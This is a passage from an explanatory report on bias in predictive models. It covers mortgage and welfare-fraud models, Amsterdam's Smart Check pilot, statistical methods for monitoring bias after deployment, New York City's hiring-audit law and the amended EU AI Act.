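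In lending, the lender pays for a mistaken approval. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study in which Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou trained a model on past US mortgage decisions and constrained the gap in approval rates. The gap fell from 17.4 points to 1.5. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by 6% for other applicants. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, but accuracy for Black applicants fell by almost 15. The false-positive rate more than quadrupled. A false positive here is an applicant the model approved but the lender had rejected, not one who defaulted, so the study doesn't show how much money lenders would lose.

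### Equality by making people worse off

The mortgage model narrowed the gap while approving more people in both groups. A correction can also close a gap by treating the better-served group worse, which philosophers call levelling down. In the clinic example at the start, the model referred 32 of the 40 ill patients in group A and 20 of the 40 in group B. It could equalise the false-negative rates by no longer referring 12 of the ill patients in group A, without helping anyone in group B.

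*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that this can be hard to avoid when scores also have to stay calibrated. Its algorithm replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-served group with the group's average. In the clinic, the average for group A is 40%. If that is too low for a referral, replacing the scores of three in eight of the group's patients cuts the number referred from 40 to 25, of whom 20 are ill, as in group B. The paper proves that no method with lower error meets both requirements, but acknowledges that people may find it hard to accept decisions based on randomly withholding information. Equalising one kind of error in this way also widens the gap in the other.

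Training for the worst-off group doesn't reward levelling down, because harming the better-served group doesn't improve the score. A loss to the better-served group isn't levelling down if someone else benefits from it. If the clinic has only 65 appointments, giving more of them to ill patients in group B leaves fewer for group A, but each appointment moved helps an ill patient.

### Removing the trait

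Many developers try to prevent bias by leaving race, sex or nationality out of the data, but this often fails because other details carry similar information. The model for benefit applications was not given anyone's group, but 52 people in group B had several addresses, compared with 12 in group A, so the address data provided much of the same information. In the study of emergency cases described earlier, removing race words at the final step failed for a similar reason.

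Bias is even harder to correct in photographs. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that images rarely come with labels for race or gender, and that the pixels showing what someone is doing also show what they look like. Researchers often rely on annotators' guesses instead. Reweighting the data by those guesses corrects the gap between perceived groups, which may not match how people identify themselves.

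A more ambitious approach transforms the data to remove all information about the group. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this can't fully succeed when base rates differ, because features that contain no information about the group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, also contain no information about the outcome. Removing only part of the group information can still leave a useful model. They calculate the best available trade-off, which gets worse as the difference in base rates grows.

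### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam used most of these ideas in Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The project began in 2019, the year a national scandal became public. An algorithm used to look for childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors.

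The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. Applicants with high scores weren't automatically rejected, but investigators could demand their bank statements or visit their homes.

In 2022, the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

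The size and even the direction of the bias in Amsterdam's welfare fraud model depended on the measure used, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. For that investigation, the city ran tests on its own data and shared the totals.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
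| Share wrongly flagged among people who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

The city reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among those who had not, it did the reverse. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the existing gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew after the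 reweighting, as did the gap in the share of wrong flags. Reweighting can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's personal data commission approved the project, but the Participation Council, which represented people on benefits, did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that using so much personal data to look for fraud was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

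### The pilot

The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also promised that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The model then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

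The bias returned in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the city could not determine whether the model discriminated.

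The extra investigations probably happened because the cutoff suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases were labelled worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits, so that cutoff would be too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The applicants may have changed. A correction balances the groups in the data it was built on, but that balance can be lost when the clues become more common in one group. Suppose the city in the first example introduces a new form, and the number of faultless applications in group A with missing documents doubles from 10 to 20. The reweighted model's false-positive rate rises to 25% for group A and stays at 13% for group B, so the correction now disadvantages the group that the original model favoured. Similarly,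 the fairest medical model at one hospital is often not the fairest at another.

Chance may also explain the result. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. A difference at least that large would occur nearly one time in five even if the model's underlying error rates were the same for both groups. The pilot may have been too small to show whether the bias was real, which would fit the city's judgment that the analysis was inconclusive.

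In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Groups nobody defined

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by migration background would not protect people who belong to several groups, such as migrant women. A model can wrongly flag people at equal rates when each trait is checked separately, yet at unequal rates for combinations of traits. Suppose a model screens 100 migrant women, 100 migrant men, 100 non-migrant women and 100 non-migrant men, none of whom have done anything wrong. If it flags 20 migrant women, 20 non-migrant men and nobody else, it wrongly flags 10% each of women, men, migrants and non-migrants,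 so checking either trait alone shows no disparity.

Checking every combination of traits soon leaves too little data for each group. Five yes-or-no traits make 32 groups, which would average 50 of the pilot's applicants each. A city can also check only the traits it thinks of. Amsterdam's bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children, and Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents.

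Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that these objections apply to caseworkers too. When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than humans, whose bias the city had not tried to correct systematically. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

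A longer test might have shown whether the bias was real, but not whether the city should have been scoring applicants for suspicion at all. De Zwart has suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That model could also be biased, overlooking some groups more than others, but its false positives would not put anyone under investigation.

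## How can growing bias be detected after deployment?

Amsterdam's welfare model looked fair to both nationality groups in the city's own tests, but not in the pilot. A system's bias can also grow later, when different people start to use it, when its developer retrains it or when its decisions shape the new training data. To detect this, an organisation has to keep measuring how the system treats each group. This is hard because serious errors are often rare and some are never recorded.

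### A monitoring procedure

1. Fix a baseline. Before launch, measure the gaps between groups on cases the model has not seen, and write down whether the comparison is with recorded labels, true outcomes or the process the model replaces.
2. Record the inputs, score, model version, final decision and later outcome for every case, including any change a person made to the model's recommendation.
3. Compute selection rates, error rates and calibration for each group at every retraining, and at regular intervals in between.
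4. Set alarm limits before seeing the results.
5. Decide in advance who may stop the system and what will replace it.

The baseline has to stay fixed from one version to the next. Suppose an alarm goes off when the gap grows by more than 2 points, and each of ten updates widens it by 1 point. If staff compare each version only with the previous one, the alarm never goes off, although the gap ends up 10 points wider. If they compare each version with the launch version, the alarm goes off at the third update.

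At each retraining, developers can run the old and new versions on the same cases, which removes chance differences between samples. Suppose the old version misses 20 of 100 ill patients and the new one misses 30. If the versions were tested on separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If they were tested on the same 100 patients, the developer might find that the new version misses 12 people the old one caught and catches only two the old one missed. A split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in a hundred.

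The last step matters because the replacement may be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. An organisation could plan to return to an earlier version of the model, or to have a second person review every rejection while it investigates.

### How many cases are enough?

A model can produce a false negative only for someone who has the condition, so most patients reveal nothing about this kind of error. To compare false-negative rates of p₁ and p₂, a hospital needs about this many ill people in each group:

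n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80% (80% power). For rates of 20% and 25%, n is about 1,090. If 5% of people have the condition, finding 1,090 who do means following about 21,800 people in each group. The last column of the table is for a small hospital that uses the model on 3,000 people a year from each group, including 150 with the condition.

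| False-negative rates | Ill people needed per group | People needed per group | Time at the small hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 22% | 6,510 | 130,000 | 43 years |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 21,800 | 7 years |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 5,800 | 2 years |
| 20% and 40% | 79 | 1,600 | 6 months |

After one year, the small hospital would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of 5 points. Even if the model missed exactly 20% of the ill patients in both groups, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well) would run from −9 to +9 points. A hospital that reports "no significant difference" should also publish the interval to show this uncertainty.

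Extra data about a large group can't make up for a lack of data about a small one. Even with unlimited records for the majority, the hospital would need about 590 ill patients from the minority to tell a rate of 20% from one of 25%.

Checking intersecting groups requires far more people. Four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 24 combinations. At 21,800 people per combination, that would take about 520,000 people even if they were all the same size. A combination that makes up 1% of patients would reach 21,800 people only after the model had scored 2.2 million.

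Eight hospitals like this one could collect enough cases for the two main groups within a year by pooling their records. But the pooled figure could hide a problem at one hospital.

Comparing selection rates takes much less data, because everyone the model scores counts towards them. Telling a rate of 20% from one of 25% takes 1,090 people per group instead of 21,800, and the hospital doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis. Selection rates are therefore a useful early warning, though they can also change because one group's health has changed.

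### Too many alarms

Frequent checks find problems sooner but also raise more false alarms. If staff run a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on new data every month, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If they track four measures for three pairs of groups each month, they run 144 tests a year and should expect about seven false alarms. They may then start to ignore real alarms too.

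A stricter test reduces false alarms but needs more data. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 12 keeps the risk of any false alarm in a year of monthly tests below 5%, but each test then needs about 1,910 ill people per group to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 25%.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which comes from factory quality control, is better at detecting slow growth. Each month, staff subtract a fixed allowance from the measured gap and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero if it turns negative. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. With an allowance of 2 points and a limit of 10, monthly gaps of 5, 3, 6 and 5 points give totals of 3, 4, 8 and 11, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month.

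If the true gap rises from zero to 4 points and each monthly measurement has a standard error of 3 points, this chart would detect the rise after about six months on average. A rule based only on the latest month, with its limit set to produce false alarms equally rarely, would take about 15 months. However, a standard error of 3 points requires about 360 ill people per group every month, so the chart doesn't solve the small hospital's problem.

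### When nobody recorded race or sex

Measures that compare groups require data on each person's group, which many organisations don't have. Hospitals record race and ethnicity inconsistently and often misclassify patients. Asking people directly is usually the most accurate method, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

Auditors often infer race from surnames and addresses. Suppose 60% of people with a person's surname belong to group B, which is odds of 3 to 2. If members of group B are also twice as likely as others to live in that person's area, the odds double to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

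Random mistakes in guessing people's race make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a model misses 20% of ill patients in group A and 40% in group B. If the groups are equally large and the auditor assigns a fifth of each to the other, the measured rates are 24% and 36%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. To correct for this, the auditor needs to know how often the guesses are wrong, which requires a sample of people whose race is known.

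Mistakes in guessing people's group can exaggerate a gap if they follow a pattern. Suppose half of group B live in areas where most people belong to group A, and get better care there. The model misses 30% of the ill people in that half and 50% of those in the other half. An auditor who guesses from addresses alone would count the better-served half as group A. The measured miss rates would then be 23% for group A and 50% for group B, a gap of 27 points instead of the true 20.

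In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) use surnames without guessing any real person's race. They asked three image generators for portraits of people with particular surnames, from particular places or in particular jobs, and compared the racial mix of the pictures with US census data. Each generator made 100 pictures for each of 150 prompts. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than the other two. The method still relies on another AI model to classify the apparent race of the person in each picture.

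Some organisations may avoid such tests because they fear that classifying people by race is itself illegal. Mucher and colleagues argue that US law distinguishes between classifying people to investigate discrimination and classifying them to assign benefits or burdens. Courts have long accepted testing as a way to enforce housing and employment law.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

A lender that counts defaults over three years and retrains its model every month will have replaced the model 36 times before it knows how well the first one predicted default. It can watch for early signs, such as a missed payment in the first three months, but these may predict default better in one group than in another. It also has to compare loans of the same age. If 1% of borrowers default in the first year and 6% within three years, a group with newer loans will look safer than it is.

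A lender never learns whether the people it rejects would have repaid, which is called the problem of selective labels. Randomised exploration provides some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of these applicants. Suppose a lender's model rejects 10,000 people a year and the lender approves 2% of them anyway, 100 from each of two groups. If 30 of these borrowers in group A default but only 10 in group B do, the model has been too harsh on group B.

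If each loan is $5,000 and the lender recovers 60% after a default, those 40 defaults cost it $80,000, before counting interest from the other borrowers. The 40 people who default also have damaged credit records. The lender can reduce the harm by exploring only scores just below the cutoff, but it then learns nothing about people with lower scores.

Hospitals can offer extra tests to a random sample of the patients whom the model rated healthy, although they can't randomly withhold care that patients need. Suppose a model screens 10,000 people, 500 of them ill, and flags 1,000, including 400 of the ill. That leaves 9,000 unflagged, of whom 100 are ill. Testing 900 of these at random would find about ten missed cases, and the other 890 or so people would have a test they didn't need. In welfare or policing, random checks mean investigating people who aren't suspected of anything, which is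 much harder to justify.

### When the model shapes the outcomes

A model can also look accurate because people act on its scores. In the invented example below, doctors test everyone the model flags but find only a fifth of the ill patients it misses.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients, of 1,000 people | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged and diagnosed | 40 | 25 |
| Missed by the model, diagnosed later | 2 | 5 |
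| Missed and never diagnosed | 8 | 20 |
| True false-negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| False-negative rate in the records | 5% | 17% |

The records show a gap of 12 points instead of 30. If doctors tested only the flagged patients, both recorded rates would be zero, and the model would appear perfectly fair. The next version would also learn from records with 42 ill people in group A and 30 in group B, although the groups are equally ill. Treatment can distort the records in the other direction, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if treatment prevents the illness.

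One solution is to hold out a random share of patients, whose doctors decide without seeing the model's score. The model can't influence these patients' outcomes, though doctors also miss disease. With 5% of patients held out, telling false-negative rates of 20% and 25% apart would require 436,000 patients per group. If the model helps patients, those held out lose that help, so holding them out becomes harder to defend as evidence of a benefit builds up.

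Another option is to test the model on a fixed set of old cases that specialists have labelled independently and that developers never use for training or for choosing between versions. This puts no patient at a disadvantage, but the cases gradually become less representative of current patients.

Paired-case testing, the method used in the study of emergency cases, doesn't require outcome data and needs far fewer cases. If changing a patient's race alters 10% of the answers, and three quarters of those changes favour the same group, about 290 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. Developers can run the same pairs on every new version.

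Testing with altered cases misses bias that works through addresses or other clues, and it can't show which of two answers is right. Testing software this way harms nobody if the records are secure, but sending invented applications to an employer or a benefits office deceives the staff and takes time from real applicants.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, makes employers test their automated hiring tools for bias. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the US. Each year, an independent auditor must compare the rates at which a tool selects or scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. They risk fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

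Enforcement has been weak. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the New York State Comptroller's review of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. These figures don't show how many employers comply or whether hiring became fairer.

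The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who treats the tool's score as one factor among several could therefore argue that the law doesn't apply.

The rules also leave choices to auditors and employers. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can exclude data from certain periods if the exclusion is disclosed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report further problems with data requirements, data reliability and the groups covered. They work for a company that sells auditing software, so they have both experience of the subject and a commercial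 interest in it.

A yearly audit is also a poor way to detect growing bias. Suppose a tool selects 20% of group A all year, while its selection rate for group B falls steadily from 19% to 14%. The average rates for the year give a disparate impact ratio of 0.83, which passes the common 0.8 rule of thumb, although the ratio has fallen to 0.70 by the end of the year.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The law firm WilmerHale, in its November advice to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects more aggressive enforcement now that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*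 (2026).

### The EU AI Act after its 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act puts more duties on providers, the companies that build AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems must look for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Article 10 also requires them to manage how they collect and prepare data.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, sets the following dates:

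| Date | What has to comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard by October 2026.

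High-risk systems, except those meant for public authorities, are exempt if they are already in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A feedback loop can make a system more biased without any change to its design, so an older hiring tool could get worse and remain exempt. Providers and regulators may also disagree about whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

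The amendments make it easier to collect the data needed for monitoring. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data, including race, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, they have to meet six conditions:

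- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and strong security protects the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

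Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but lawmakers restored the strict one. The amendments also extend the permission to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. For these groups, the text specifically mentions feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. However, it states that the wider permission creates no duty to look for bias.

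Two of the conditions could hinder long-term monitoring. If a provider has to delete the data after correcting a bias, it may need to collect new data to check whether the bias has returned. The ban on sharing could also make it harder for outside auditors to repeat the provider's tests.

### Proposals for US hospitals

As US federal requirements narrow, recent proposals ask hospital leaders to act. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) asks them to set up oversight before using an AI tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. The article includes a checklist to use before buying a tool, sample contract clauses and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race as a variable. It applies existing frameworks and doesn't test whether hospitals that follow its advice reduce disparities.

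The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, has proposed a framework with more frequent reporting. According to DHInsights, the framework includes quarterly reports in plain language and records of how well each algorithm performs for different groups.

A small hospital would learn little about missed diagnoses from quarterly reports. The hospital in the earlier example would have about 37 ill patients per group each quarter, so a measured gap of zero would have a confidence interval of 18 points either way. It may also lack access to the vendor's model or to results from other hospitals. These limits are practical reasons not to monitor error rates alone. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and for safety-net systems, which treat many patients with low incomes or no insurance. A small hospital could still track selection rates and run paired cases after each update, and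 its contract could require the vendor to report error rates by group across all customers.
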